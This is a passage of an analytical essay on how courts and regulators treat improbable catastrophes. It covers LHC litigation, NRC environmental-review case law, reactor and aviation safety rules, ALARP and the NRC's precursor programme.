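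His main precedent for stopping an activity because of an unlikely disaster is a 1946 case in which a railway sued a coal company in Kentucky. The company was removing the pillars of coal that held up its mine, and the railway feared a landslide onto its track. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The trial judge refused an injunction because a slide could kill someone only if a train was passing at the time. The appeal court reversed the decision, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

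That wording would cover a black hole, but the trial judge had found a landslide possible and even probable, so the only improbable step was the arrival of a train. With the LHC, the doubt was whether the mechanism existed at all. The US Supreme Court has since made such injunctions harder to get. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (November 2008), it held that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Taken literally, this rules out an injunction against any one-in-a-million disaster, however large, unless the plaintiff persuades the court that exposure to the risk is itself the harm.

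The rules on expert evidence do not solve the problem either. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, federal judges must exclude unreliable scientific testimony. They consider, among other things, whether a theory is testable, peer reviewed and generally accepted in its field. Johnson points out that only a catastrophe that destroyed everything, including the court, could prove the critics' theory, while years of safe operation would not prove that the collider was safe. He thinks general acceptance means little when the community judging the theory also wants to run the experiment. There would be no case if most physicists had agreed with the critics, because CERN would never have built the collider.

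He overstates the first point. Astronomers can check whether old white dwarfs exist, and the 2008 safety argument depended on their survival. But his doubts about acceptance are reasonable. Another *Daubert* factor, the known or potential error rate, is also hard to apply because, as Ord and colleagues found, nobody has reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments.

Cost-benefit analysis is the last of the three tools. The judge and scholar Richard Posner had applied it to the Brookhaven collider. He valued ten years of research at $2.1 billion and the costs at $1.7 billion, and assumed a one-in-ten-million chance of human extinction per year. He took $50,000 as the value of a life, multiplied it by six billion people and doubled the result to allow for future generations. After discounting, extinction came to a loss of $500 trillion:

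$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (0.000001 × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

Posner's calculation suggests that the collider is not worth running, but he admitted that he had chosen the benefit figure arbitrarily. Johnson raised the benefit to $3.0 billion, lowered the value of a life to $35,000 and got a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have forgotten to apply Posner's doubling. Correcting this reduces the gain to about $950 million but does not affect Johnson's point.

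Posner's conclusion depends just as much on the probability, which is a guess. With his other figures, the collider breaks even at a risk of one in 12.5 million per year, and his guess could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The next table keeps his probability and changes only the value of the loss, using figures Johnson discusses.

| How to value extinction | Total loss | Expected loss over ten years |
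|---|---|---|
| American tort law, which awards nothing for death itself | $0 | $0 |
| Posner's estimate | $500 trillion | $500 million |
| $5 million for each person alive | $30 quadrillion | $30 billion |
| $129,000 for each year of life until the Sun destroys the Earth | $3.87 septillion | $3.9 quintillion |

If the loss is infinite, a judge would have to forbid the experiment unless the probability of harm is exactly zero. The judge would then have to decide whether the 2008 safety paper's conclusion of "no risk of any significance" means zero or one in a trillion.

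### Judging the experts as well as the physics

Johnson proposes that judges examine how likely the experts are to be wrong, which they can do without mastering the physics. He divides the inquiry into four parts:

- **Theory.** How new is the theory behind the safety claim, and how fast is it changing?
- **Scientific work.** How long is the argument, how many assumptions does it need and how good are its data? The LHC argument used eight white dwarfs, and the observations of five of them came from a single paper.
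- **Group psychology.** Does the community discourage doubt, or look mainly for evidence that supports what it hopes is true?
- **Incentives.** Do the assessors' jobs or reputations depend on the answer?

Courts have experience with the last two questions, and can order people to hand over documents and testify under oath. Johnson says it would be a scandal if a drug company relied on its own employees to declare a drug safe. He also gives some evidence that physicists managed how they spoke about risk. CERN's chief scientific officer told a reporter that officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small.

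In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson suggests that judges also compare what experts say about their own experiment with what they say about other fields. The physicist Lisa Randall considered it safe to ignore the danger from the LHC, yet she wrote that financial experts overlooked unlikely events, failed to question their assumptions and had conflicts of interest. The comparison is useful for cross-examination, but it does not prove that she was inconsistent, because someone can reasonably trust well-tested physics more than models of the mortgage market.

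Some of the evidence is weak. Johnson cites a talk at which CERN's John Ellis asked whether anyone in the audience thought microscopic black holes would be stable, and reminded them that he was holding a laser pointer. Johnson takes this to mean that dissent was unwelcome, but it may only have been a joke. A better example is the magnet that exploded during a test at the LHC in 2007. Its designers and four engineering reviews had all missed a simple imbalance of forces. The failure shows that repeated review by capable people can miss a basic mistake, although it had nothing to do with black holes.

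### Would judges replace science with suspicion?

Johnson anticipates the objection that his method would undermine science generally, because a lawyer could attack any scientific claim by pointing out that scientists once believed the Sun went round the Earth. He therefore asks for selective doubt, with more trust in old theories than in new ones and in short arguments than in long ones.

Nearly all frontier research would raise concerns under his questions, because it is new and complicated and the people who understand it usually work on it. Suppose that every dangerous experiment would raise these concerns, but so would 95 percent of harmless ones. Finding such concerns would then raise the odds of danger by only about 5 percent. Evidence of bias is a reason to give a safety report less weight, but the judge still has to estimate the danger without relying on the report. This is again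 the problem of estimating P(X|¬A), which interviewing the physicists does not solve.

Critics have incentives too. Ellis accused some of the LHC's opponents of acting for money, and a campaigner who has publicly predicted disaster may find it hard to back down. Johnson recognises that experts on both sides have a personal stake, though most of his examples are from CERN's side.

The other objection is that anyone could halt anything by alleging a large enough harm. Johnson also warns that frivolous objectors could manipulate the courts. The German requirement of a coherent mechanism would easily exclude many such claims, but not every claim about black holes, because physicists had published theories in which the LHC could make them, and the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued in 2008 that scientists could not rule out the danger. Johnson sets no threshold for such cases. He calls himself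 agnostic on whether a judge should have stopped the LHC, so two judges could follow his method and reach opposite conclusions. The Hiroshima High Court ruled twice for halting the Ikata reactor and twice against, even though it had written guidelines to apply.

His questions are more useful for deciding whether a court should ask for better evidence. If every assessor works for the operator, a judge could require an independent review before the activity begins. That requires much less proof than a permanent ban, and it would be least disruptive years before the start date. The Cassini suit came too late for this because the rocket was already on the launch pad.

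The questions also have more force when a court can compare the operator's estimate with an independent one. At Fukushima, government seismologists with no stake in the plant had published a warning, and TEPCO referred it to an engineering society whose tsunami committee included many people from the power industry. A court could have asked about those connections, and about why TEPCO preferred to wait for the committee when it already had a specific outside warning, without having to imagine an unknown flaw.

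## Court review of agencies' risk estimates

When someone challenges a government agency's risk estimate in an American court, the judges review the agency's reasoning rather than estimate the risk themselves. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, they must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". To pass this test, an agency has to consider every important aspect of the problem, explain its decision and answer comments that challenge a basic premise.

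If an agency estimates the yearly chance of an accident at one in a million and reasonably explains how it got there, a judge who thinks one in 100,000 is more likely must still uphold the decision. If the agency gives no explanation, the judge should send the decision back even if the estimate is right. The agency may then reach the same result for better reasons.

Most of the cases below arose under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The "hard look" test in the Cassini case is based on this law. NEPA governs only procedure, so an agency that has studied a danger carefully may still approve the project. No study can cover everything, so courts have had to decide when a catastrophe is too improbable for an agency to have to include it.

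### Leaving out a remote catastrophe

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, approved the construction of two reactors about 17 miles from Charlotte, North Carolina. Its environmental statement discussed a "Class 9" accident only in general terms. In such an accident, every safety system fails and the radioactive core is exposed to the air. The Commission conceded that the consequences could be severe but considered the probability so small that the risk was extremely low.

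A 1957 report for the Commission gives an idea of what "small" meant. Some experts had refused to estimate the probability of a major accident because they thought any number would be meaningless. Others gave figures from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per year for each large reactor. The report estimated that such an accident could kill up to 3,400 people, at a reactor about a seventh the size of those planned near Charlotte. If each accident killed 3,400 people, the highest probability would mean an average of one death every 29 years for each reactor, and the lowest would mean one every 290,000 years.

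In *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the licence. Writing for the court, Chief Judge Markey held that an agency must consider both probability and consequences, but that a probability can be so low that the event is "almost totally unworthy of consideration". He did not say how low it must be. The opponents had not challenged the finding of low probability or the method behind it, so the court did not need to decide which end of the range was right. In 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission abandoned its policy of leaving severe accidents out of environmental statements.

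Markey also quoted a 1972 ruling that agencies need not study "remote and speculative possibilities". That ruling was about alternatives to a project, such as an alternative that would require Congress to repeal the antitrust laws. Courts later applied the phrase to accidents. A risk is remote if its probability is low, and speculative if there is little evidence about it. A well-measured risk of one in a billion is therefore remote but not speculative. Nobody may know whether the risk from a new and untested hazard is remote.

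In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule requiring licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would never leak. The NRC had admitted that water might enter the repository after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion, and had called the evidence that it could find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". The Court found that the NRC had considered and disclosed the uncertainty, and that it could settle the question for all plants in a single rule because their waste would go to a common repository.

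The NRC defended the assumption as the most likely outcome, but this left out the expected harm from a less likely leak. The NRC also argued that it had been cautious elsewhere, by assuming that all radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. That caution offsets optimism about leaks only if the two effects are similar in size. In court, nobody seriously disputed the prediction that there would be no leaks, so the justices did not examine it. They did agree that an agency must take all significant environmental risks into account in its decisions.

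*Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* concerned a reactor 25 miles from Philadelphia. The NRC had refused to consider design changes, such as filtered vents, that would make a severe accident less harmful. Its lawyers argued that severe accidents were remote and speculative. Judge Becker (1989), writing for the Third Circuit, replied that the NRC had never made this finding and its lawyers could not make it afterwards. He also thought the claim implausible after Three Mile Island, given that the NRC had devoted $50 million to studying such accidents. A dissenting NRC commissioner had cited the agency's own estimate of a 50–50 chance of an accident at least as severe as Three Mile Island within 20 years. With about 100 reactors running, that is a chance of roughly one in 2,900 per reactor per year.

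The court sent the matter back to the NRC. Becker reasoned that the same accident is a greater risk in a crowded area, and the NRC expected about seven million people to live within 50 miles of Limerick by 2000. But the court allowed the NRC to leave out a separate analysis of sabotage, which the agency thought probabilistic risk assessment could not yet analyze. The opponents cited at least eleven acts of sabotage by insiders between 1971 and 1981, but had not proposed a workable method for analyzing the risk. Judge Scirica dissented on this point because he thought the NRC should have to prove that it could not study sabotage, and he found no law that lets an agency ignore a risk because it cannot be quantified.

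### Terrorism and leaking fuel pools

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, two appeals courts disagreed about whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to study the risk of terrorism. The first case concerned a spent-fuel storage site at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The NRC argued that an attack was, as a matter of law, too remote and speculative to require study, and that nobody could determine its probability. Judge Thomas (2006), in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found this hard to reconcile with the agency's "top to bottom" review of security against the same threat. He held that the NRC could study likely methods of attack, weak points and releases of radiation without quantifying the probability of an attack. The site's opponents wanted an account of the range of likely effects, which is less than a worst-case analysis.

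In the second case, New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack before renewing the Oyster Creek plant's licence. In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Roth (2009) ruled for the NRC, holding that NEPA covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the agency's decision. An aircraft attack would require both a crime and a failure by the agencies that protect the airspace, which the NRC does not control. The NRC had also found that an attack would do no more damage than a severe accident, and New Jersey had not shown that a more meaningful analysis was possible.

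The courts disagreed mainly about whether the NRC must study harm that a criminal would cause. In the Diablo Canyon case, the Ninth Circuit asked whether an attack was too improbable to consider. Under the Third Circuit's test, the NRC could leave even a fairly likely attack out of its study because someone else would be the main cause. Judge Roth also noted that Diablo Canyon involved a new facility, whereas Oyster Creek already existed.

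Her second reason concerns only the consequences. Even if an attack would do the same damage as an accident, its probability should still be added to the probability of an accident to get the total risk. The NRC called the risk of sabotage small, but it also considered the threat impossible to quantify accurately.

In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) claim that spent fuel could safely remain in cooling pools for longer than planned. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, explains that the NRC had relied on the minor effects of past leaks and on its programme for enforcing safety rules. The 2012 court required the NRC to analyse the extra years of storage instead. It also held that an agency may skip analysing an event's consequences only if the event is so remote and speculative that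 its probability is effectively zero.

| Case | What the agency had to do about probability | What it had to do about consequences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carolina* (1975) | Consider it; an unchallenged finding that an accident was very unlikely was enough | Acknowledge them in general terms | Licence upheld |
| *Baltimore Gas* (1983) | Disclose the uncertainty behind its prediction | Consider them once for all plants; licensing boards could then assume no leaks | Rule upheld |
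| *Limerick* (1989), design changes | Make its own finding before calling an accident remote | Consider ways to reduce the harm at that site | Sent back |
| *Mothers for Peace* (2006) | Consider the chance of an attack, without necessarily giving a number | Study the range of likely effects | Sent back |
| *New Jersey* (2009) | Nothing, because the causal link was too weak | Nothing beyond its existing study of severe accidents | NRC's refusal upheld |
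| *New York* (2012) | Look ahead as well as at past leaks | Study them unless the probability is effectively zero | Sent back |

### Changes in 2025

In May 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to interfere less in environmental reviews. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah, which an agency had approved without fully studying the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Court upheld the approval and said that judges should not "micromanage" agencies' choices about how broad and deep a study should be if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Leaving out an improbable accident can be such a choice, so the omission is now harder to challenge in court, although the agency must still explain its decision.

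Agencies also lost the common rules for carrying out NEPA that the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, had issued. Until 1986 the rules required a worst-case analysis when important information was missing. Thomas quotes the replacement rule, which required agencies to consider catastrophic consequences "even if their probability of occurrence is low". The analysis needed credible scientific support and could not be based on pure conjecture.

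The Council withdrew its regulations effective April 2025. Agencies still have their own procedures and must follow the Act, which now refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. A one-in-a-million accident with a well-understood cause might count as foreseeable, but opponents can no longer cite a general rule that expressly covers improbable catastrophes. The withdrawal matters less for the NRC, because Becker held in 1989 that the Council's rules did not bind an agency that had not adopted them, and the NRC had rejected the worst-case requirement.

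### The 2026 ruling on reactor accidents

On 21 July 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied the more deferential standard to the NRC's estimates of reactor accident risk. The NRC can renew a reactor's licence for up to twenty years at a time, and it uses a general environmental study to settle issues common to all plants. In 2024 it revised this study and rated the impact of severe accidents as "small" for every plant. Two campaign groups, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, argued that the NRC had neglected ageing components and climate change, both of which could make accidents more likely.

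The judges first had to decide whether the groups could sue. Some of the groups' members lived near the plants, and the court accepted their exposure to the risk of a severe accident as an injury in itself. The groups therefore did not have to show that an accident was likely.

The NRC's rating of "small" refers to expected harm, which the agency calls "probability-weighted consequences". In 1996 it calculated deliberately high upper bounds for this harm and judged even those to be small. Its 2024 estimates averaged about 120 times lower, although they included dangers such as earthquakes that the 1996 study had not quantified. The NRC described this as a "decrease of more than 10,000 percent", and Garcia repeated the phrase. A risk cannot decrease by more than 100 percent, and a 120-fold reduction is a decrease of about 99.2 percent. This error does not affect the NRC's main point that the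 risk would have to be more than 100 times its estimate before the rating came into question. The groups did not dispute that point.

Garcia reasoned that ageing and climate change matter here only because they affect the chance of an accident. The NRC had to consider them, but the large margin was relevant to how closely it had to examine them. The agency expected other factors to raise the risk four- or fivefold, far less than the margin. It had also discussed its uncertainties at length and argued that cautious assumptions elsewhere made its results too high.

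The NRC had assumed that components fail at a constant rate as they age. It argued that its maintenance and inspection rules keep failure rates roughly steady, and that its staff had identified gaps in knowledge in 2014 and years of research had followed. The groups replied that the court had refused to accept such a programme as evidence in *New York v. NRC*. Garcia distinguished the two cases because the NRC had used its programme as a substitute for analysis in 2012, but in 2024 used it to support one assumption in a detailed study of future accidents.

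The NRC did not model how climate change might worsen storms. It had found that winds and floods usually contribute much less to the risk than earthquakes and fires. Plants must also withstand natural hazards, and the agency planned to revisit the study every ten years. The court accepted the omission because no party had offered an estimate, "or even speculation", that worse storms could use up much of the margin.

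The court denied the petition. It also upheld the NRC's decision not to require a second study from plants that had already studied ways to limit severe accidents. Opponents with evidence about a particular plant can still ask the NRC to waive the general finding, and an operator must disclose significant new information.

A 120-fold margin protects against error much better than the margin at Skull Valley, where the estimate was only 14 percent below the limit. The 120-fold margin would easily have covered the fourfold gap between the 1975 prediction of core melts and the worldwide record, but not the error in Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery, which failed at almost 400 times the predicted rate.

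The margin also gives less protection if ageing affects several safeguards at once. If an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail, and ageing makes each five times more likely to fail, the accident becomes 125 times more likely, which is more than the margin. The NRC's monitoring would probably reveal such a large rise in safeguard failures, so the court had some reason to give weight to the maintenance rules as well as the margin.

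An average can also hide a plant with little margin. If nine plants had margins of 133 and a tenth had a margin of 3, the average would still be 120. The waiver procedure could help there, but the plant's neighbours would have to prove that their case was special, and they would first have to discover the problem unless the operator disclosed it.

### When the statute sets the threshold

NEPA only requires agencies to study risks. Other laws set the conditions for acting on them, and their wording determines how much a very small probability matters.

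In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene Case, the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level from ten parts per million to one. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, held that the agency first had to show that existing exposure posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2 percent benzene might well be. He left the risks in between to the agency's judgment, and held that it could make cautious assumptions and did not need scientific certainty.

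The two examples are further apart than they should be because one figure is the risk from a single drink and the other is from regular exposure. Someone who took ten such drinks a day for seventy years would face a total risk of about one in 3,900, which is no longer obviously insignificant.

Uncertainty worked against the agency in the Benzene Case, unlike in most of the nuclear cases. The NRC had used low probabilities to justify doing less, and its opponents had to find fault with those estimates. OSHA had to show that a risk was large enough before it could regulate more strictly. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that this requirement made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

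Congress can also require an agency to ban a substance however small its risk. The Delaney Clause prohibited any colour additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The Food and Drug Administration nevertheless approved two dyes that caused cancer in animals, because it calculated that a consumer's lifetime cancer risk was at most one in nine million from one dye and one in 19 billion from the other. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the risks were trivial but held that the law allowed no exception for them, so more accurate estimates would not have changed the result.

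### How far judges should defer

The main argument for deference is that judges lack the expertise and time to produce better estimates. The Limerick licensing board held 95 days of hearings and compiled a 20,000-page transcript, and no appeals court could repeat that work. The Supreme Court also said in *Baltimore Gas* that Congress, the agencies, the states and ultimately the public should decide how far to rely on nuclear power. Judges who assess the danger themselves may also be inconsistent, as the Hiroshima High Court was over the Ikata reactor.

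However, courts defer most to agencies' estimates where those estimates tend to be least reliable. In a passage that Becker quotes, the Supreme Court told judges to be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". Agencies have little data in such areas, and their arguments are more likely to contain unnoticed flaws.

A court can uphold an assumption even when the judge doubts it. At Limerick, the NRC counted only one year of economic damage from an accident, although it recognised that some land might have to stay closed for more than thirty. If losses continued at the same rate for thirty years, the NRC would have counted only about 3 percent of them. Judge Becker called one year "surprisingly short" and observed that convention centre planners look further ahead, but he upheld the cutoff because later losses were so uncertain.

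An agency may also have a stake in its risk estimate. The Atomic Energy Commission had a duty to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Markey considered the potential conflict obvious but found no sign that it had affected the decision. Congress separated the two functions in 1974.

Judges don't need scientific training to check whether an agency made the finding its lawyers rely on, whether it treats the same danger as serious elsewhere, and whether it has considered future risks as well as past events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost cases in 1989, 2006 and 2012 on points like these. But such checks are unlikely to reveal a physical cause of harm that every expert has missed.

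When challengers do win, the agency may only have to improve its analysis. After the 2012 ruling, the NRC studied how fuel pools might leak and how far the leaks could spread. It still concluded that the fuel could safely stay in the pools, and in 2016 the D.C. Circuit upheld the new study.

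## Regulatory practice when the numbers are uncertain

Nuclear and aviation regulators have used very small probability estimates for about fifty years to compare designs and to decide which faults to investigate, but they seldom approve a reactor or an aircraft because of a low number alone. Their reluctance is useful evidence of how far such numbers can be trusted, since these agencies have seen many estimates prove wrong. It is not conclusive, because some of the safeguards they require are older than the estimates. Engineers put containment buildings around reactors in the 1950s, before anyone could calculate the chance of a meltdown, and agencies may have kept some rules out of habit. Regulators have also made exceptions, as in the Skull Valley case, where the NRC decided whether to consider a crash at all based on its estimated probability.

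### Calculated risk and defence in depth

Defence in depth means requiring several separate safeguards whatever the calculated probability of an accident. A reactor has metal cladding around its fuel, a steel vessel around its core and usually a containment building around both. According to course notes from a Department of Nuclear Science and Engineering, American rules also require emergency cooling to work when the largest coolant pipe breaks completely, outside power fails, and one active component fails in the worst possible place, all at once. A designer cannot avoid this requirement by calculating that the combination is extremely unlikely.

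Regulators also require safety margins. A pipe that can withstand twice the highest pressure expected in service has a margin of two, which allows for errors in the expected pressure and for weak spots in the metal.

An NRC review of the agency's documents found several stated purposes for defence in depth, including making up for lack of knowledge about reactors and increasing confidence in the results of probabilistic risk assessment. In Ord and colleagues' formula, an extra safeguard can lower P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. In their example, a possible flaw adds one in a million to the chance of catastrophe. A further barrier that works nine times out of ten, even when the original analysis is wrong, would cut that addition to one in ten million.

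In 1999 the NRC's Commissioners endorsed "risk-informed" decisions, which weigh the calculated risk together with other evidence, but not "risk-based" decisions, which follow from the calculated number alone. Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies the risk-informed approach to changes at existing plants. Suppose an operator wants to keep a pump out of service longer for maintenance, and calculates that this would raise core damage frequency by five in ten million per year. The guide treats any increase below one in a million per year as very small, but the operator must still show that the change complies with the regulations and preserves defence in depth and adequate safety margins, and must monitor its effects. An increase above one in 100,000 per year would normally rule the change out.

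### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations and speed up licensing. It gave the agency nine months to propose new rules and eighteen to finish them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*.

In March 2026, the NRC approved the Part 53 rules for new reactors. According to Mondaq, these rules make risk assessment central to safety classification, emergency planning and security, whereas under the older rules it mostly complements other methods. Applicants may use a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic method or a combination. However, eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements* (2026) requires them to analyze certain accidents conservatively, assuming that only equipment formally classed as safety-related is available.

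Part 53 keeps defence in depth to allow for uncertainties, including limits of knowledge and modelling (CustomsMobile, *Defense in depth*, 2026). For accidents outside the conservative analysis, it forbids relying exclusively on a single design feature, human action or programme, "no matter how robust". But applicants must also use the risk assessment, with other methods, to judge whether their defence in depth is adequate. If the assessment overlooks a cause that disables two barriers, it will overstate the protection they give.

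In May 2026, the NRC proposed separate rules for microreactors, called Part 57. An applicant would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) describes two ways to show this. The applicant could analyse a deliberately severe accident, or only the accidents it considers credible. The second option leaves more room for a mistaken judgement about probability. As further defence in depth, the proposal would limit each reactor to 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material, which would limit the possible release even if the accident analysis were wrong. The NRC asked whether it should replace this limit with a performance test.

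Other proposals rely more on calculation. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing some fixed licensing requirements with risk-informed ones (Balch & Bingham, *NRC proposes changes to reactor licensing regs*, 2026). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*). A September proposal would apply a graded approach to earthquake design, making the requirements depend more on risk. Nieh said that this proposal "maintains strong safety margins" (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

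None of these changes makes American nuclear regulation risk-based, but together they make it depend more on the quality of the estimates. Removing a requirement that adds cost but little safety would be sensible. But the usual way to identify such a requirement is to calculate how little it reduces the risk, and that calculation cannot show how much the requirement protects against causes missing from the model.

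### Why aviation forbids a single fatal failure

US rules require that no single failure of an airliner's systems can cause a catastrophe, in addition to the one-in-a-billion guideline. The wiring rule in *System safety* (2024) requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure.

If one valve could bring down an aircraft, its maker would have to show that it fails no more than about once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure. If two valves must fail in the same hour to bring down the aircraft, and they fail independently, each can fail once in about 32,000 hours and still meet the same target. Testing each valve for 95,000 hours without a failure would support that rate. The single-failure rule therefore replaces a failure rate too low to test with two that engineers can test, although they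 must still justify the assumption of independence.

Hidden failures can defeat this arrangement. Suppose a backup is broken, undetected, on one flight in ten, and the main system fails once in 100 million hours. The combined risk is one in a billion per hour, which meets the guideline, but a tenth of all flights have no working backup. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added a limit for such pairs of failures. Designers must show that more redundancy is impractical, that the hidden failure is present no more than one time in a thousand, and that the remaining risk once the hidden failure has happened is about one in 100,000 per hour or lower.

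The single-failure rule has exceptions. A wing has no backup, so separate rules require designs and inspections that catch cracks before they become dangerous. The single-failure rule also depends on correctly identifying which failures are catastrophic. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a false reading from one sensor could cause a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down. Boeing had classed this failure as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would react within seconds. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

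Testing can prove software's reliability only to a limited extent, so regulators instead ask how developers wrote and checked it. The standard they accept, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. For the first group, it requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with five conditions needs at least six of these tests, while testing every combination would take 32.

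This process reduces mistakes, but nobody has shown that following it produces a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. It also mainly checks whether software meets its requirements. MCAS did what its requirements specified, and the mistake was in the requirements.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard regulators usually call "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a defendant in a criminal case must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

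Suppose an explosion at a plant would kill 20 people, and a safeguard would remove the risk for 25 years. If the chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 per year, the safeguard prevents an expected 0.005 deaths. At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is £10,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the safeguard if it cost £60,000. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, sets no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, but analysts often use a factor of up to ten for severe accidents. At a factor of ten, the plant would have to install the safeguard if it cost up to £100,000.

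| Chance of an explosion per year | Expected benefit | Highest cost the operator must accept, at a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £100,000 | £1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | £10,000 | £100,000 |
| 1 in a million | £1,000 | £10,000 |

The factor also protects against errors in the estimate. With a factor of ten, an operator that estimates the chance at one in 100,000 when it is really one in 10,000 must still install every safeguard that an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify at the true risk. That factor would not cover an error as large as the one for the 787 battery. HSE therefore expects operators to follow established good practice first, and does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as a reason to do less.

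The United States has long had a similar rule for radiation doses, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which requires operators to keep doses as far below the legal limits as they reasonably can. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to drop it. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Nieh compared the rule to telling drivers to obey a speed limit and also to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that companies would lose an incentive to keep protecting workers and the public.

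The NRC kept the scientific model behind ALARA, which treats cancer risk as proportional to dose, with no safe threshold. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency found that the evidence did not support such a threshold. A common estimate under this model is about five extra fatal cancers for every 10,000 people who each receive 1 rem. A worker who received the annual limit of 5 rem would therefore face an added lifetime risk of about one in 400 from that year's dose. HSE's guidance regards a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as intolerable for most workers. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports that Nieh did not expect existing plants to change much. However, the limit itself provides much weaker protection than the practice it would replace.

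### Learning from near misses

Regulators can also correct an estimate after approval, if they learn in time that it was wrong. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence at Three Mile Island ended in a partial meltdown.

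The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, after the Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study called for more use of operating experience. Its analysts read the event reports that plants must file, discard the minor ones and analyse the rest with a risk model of the plant. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. After an event such as a loss of outside power, analysts estimate the chance that it would have led to core damage, given everything that failed. If equipment was broken but no such event occurred, they estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

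For example, suppose a broken emergency generator raises core damage frequency by one in 100,000 per year and stays broken for 96 days:

0.00001 × 96/365 ≈ 0.0000026

This is 2.6 in a million, above the usual threshold of one in a million, so the fault counts as a precursor. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers 165 event reports that plants filed in 2024, of which analysts discarded 141 at the first screening. The analysts identified ten precursors, including one that the plant had not reported. Six of the ten involved faults in emergency diesel generators or their supporting equipment. In July, Unit 1 at South Texas lost outside power and shut down, and its backup systems started. Analysts estimated the chance of core damage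 in that event at four in a million.

The programme identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, its lowest ten-year total. Two important ones, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. On average, each contributed about 67 times as much as each of the other 72. One was the windstorm that hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in August 2020, for which the NRC put the chance of core damage at about one in 1,250. The NRC found that winds and floods usually add little to the risk, which may be true of most plants, but a single storm can add a lot, as it did at Duane Arnold.

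Hunter found no significant upward trend and took this as evidence that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight were working. With 74 events, however, the rate in one half of the decade would have to be about 60 percent higher than in the other for the difference to be statistically significant. There were only two important precursors, too few to show any trend. Sixteen generator faults counted as precursors in the latest three years, equaling the highest three-year total on record. The generators are the main protection when outside power fails, so this deserves attention even without a significant trend.

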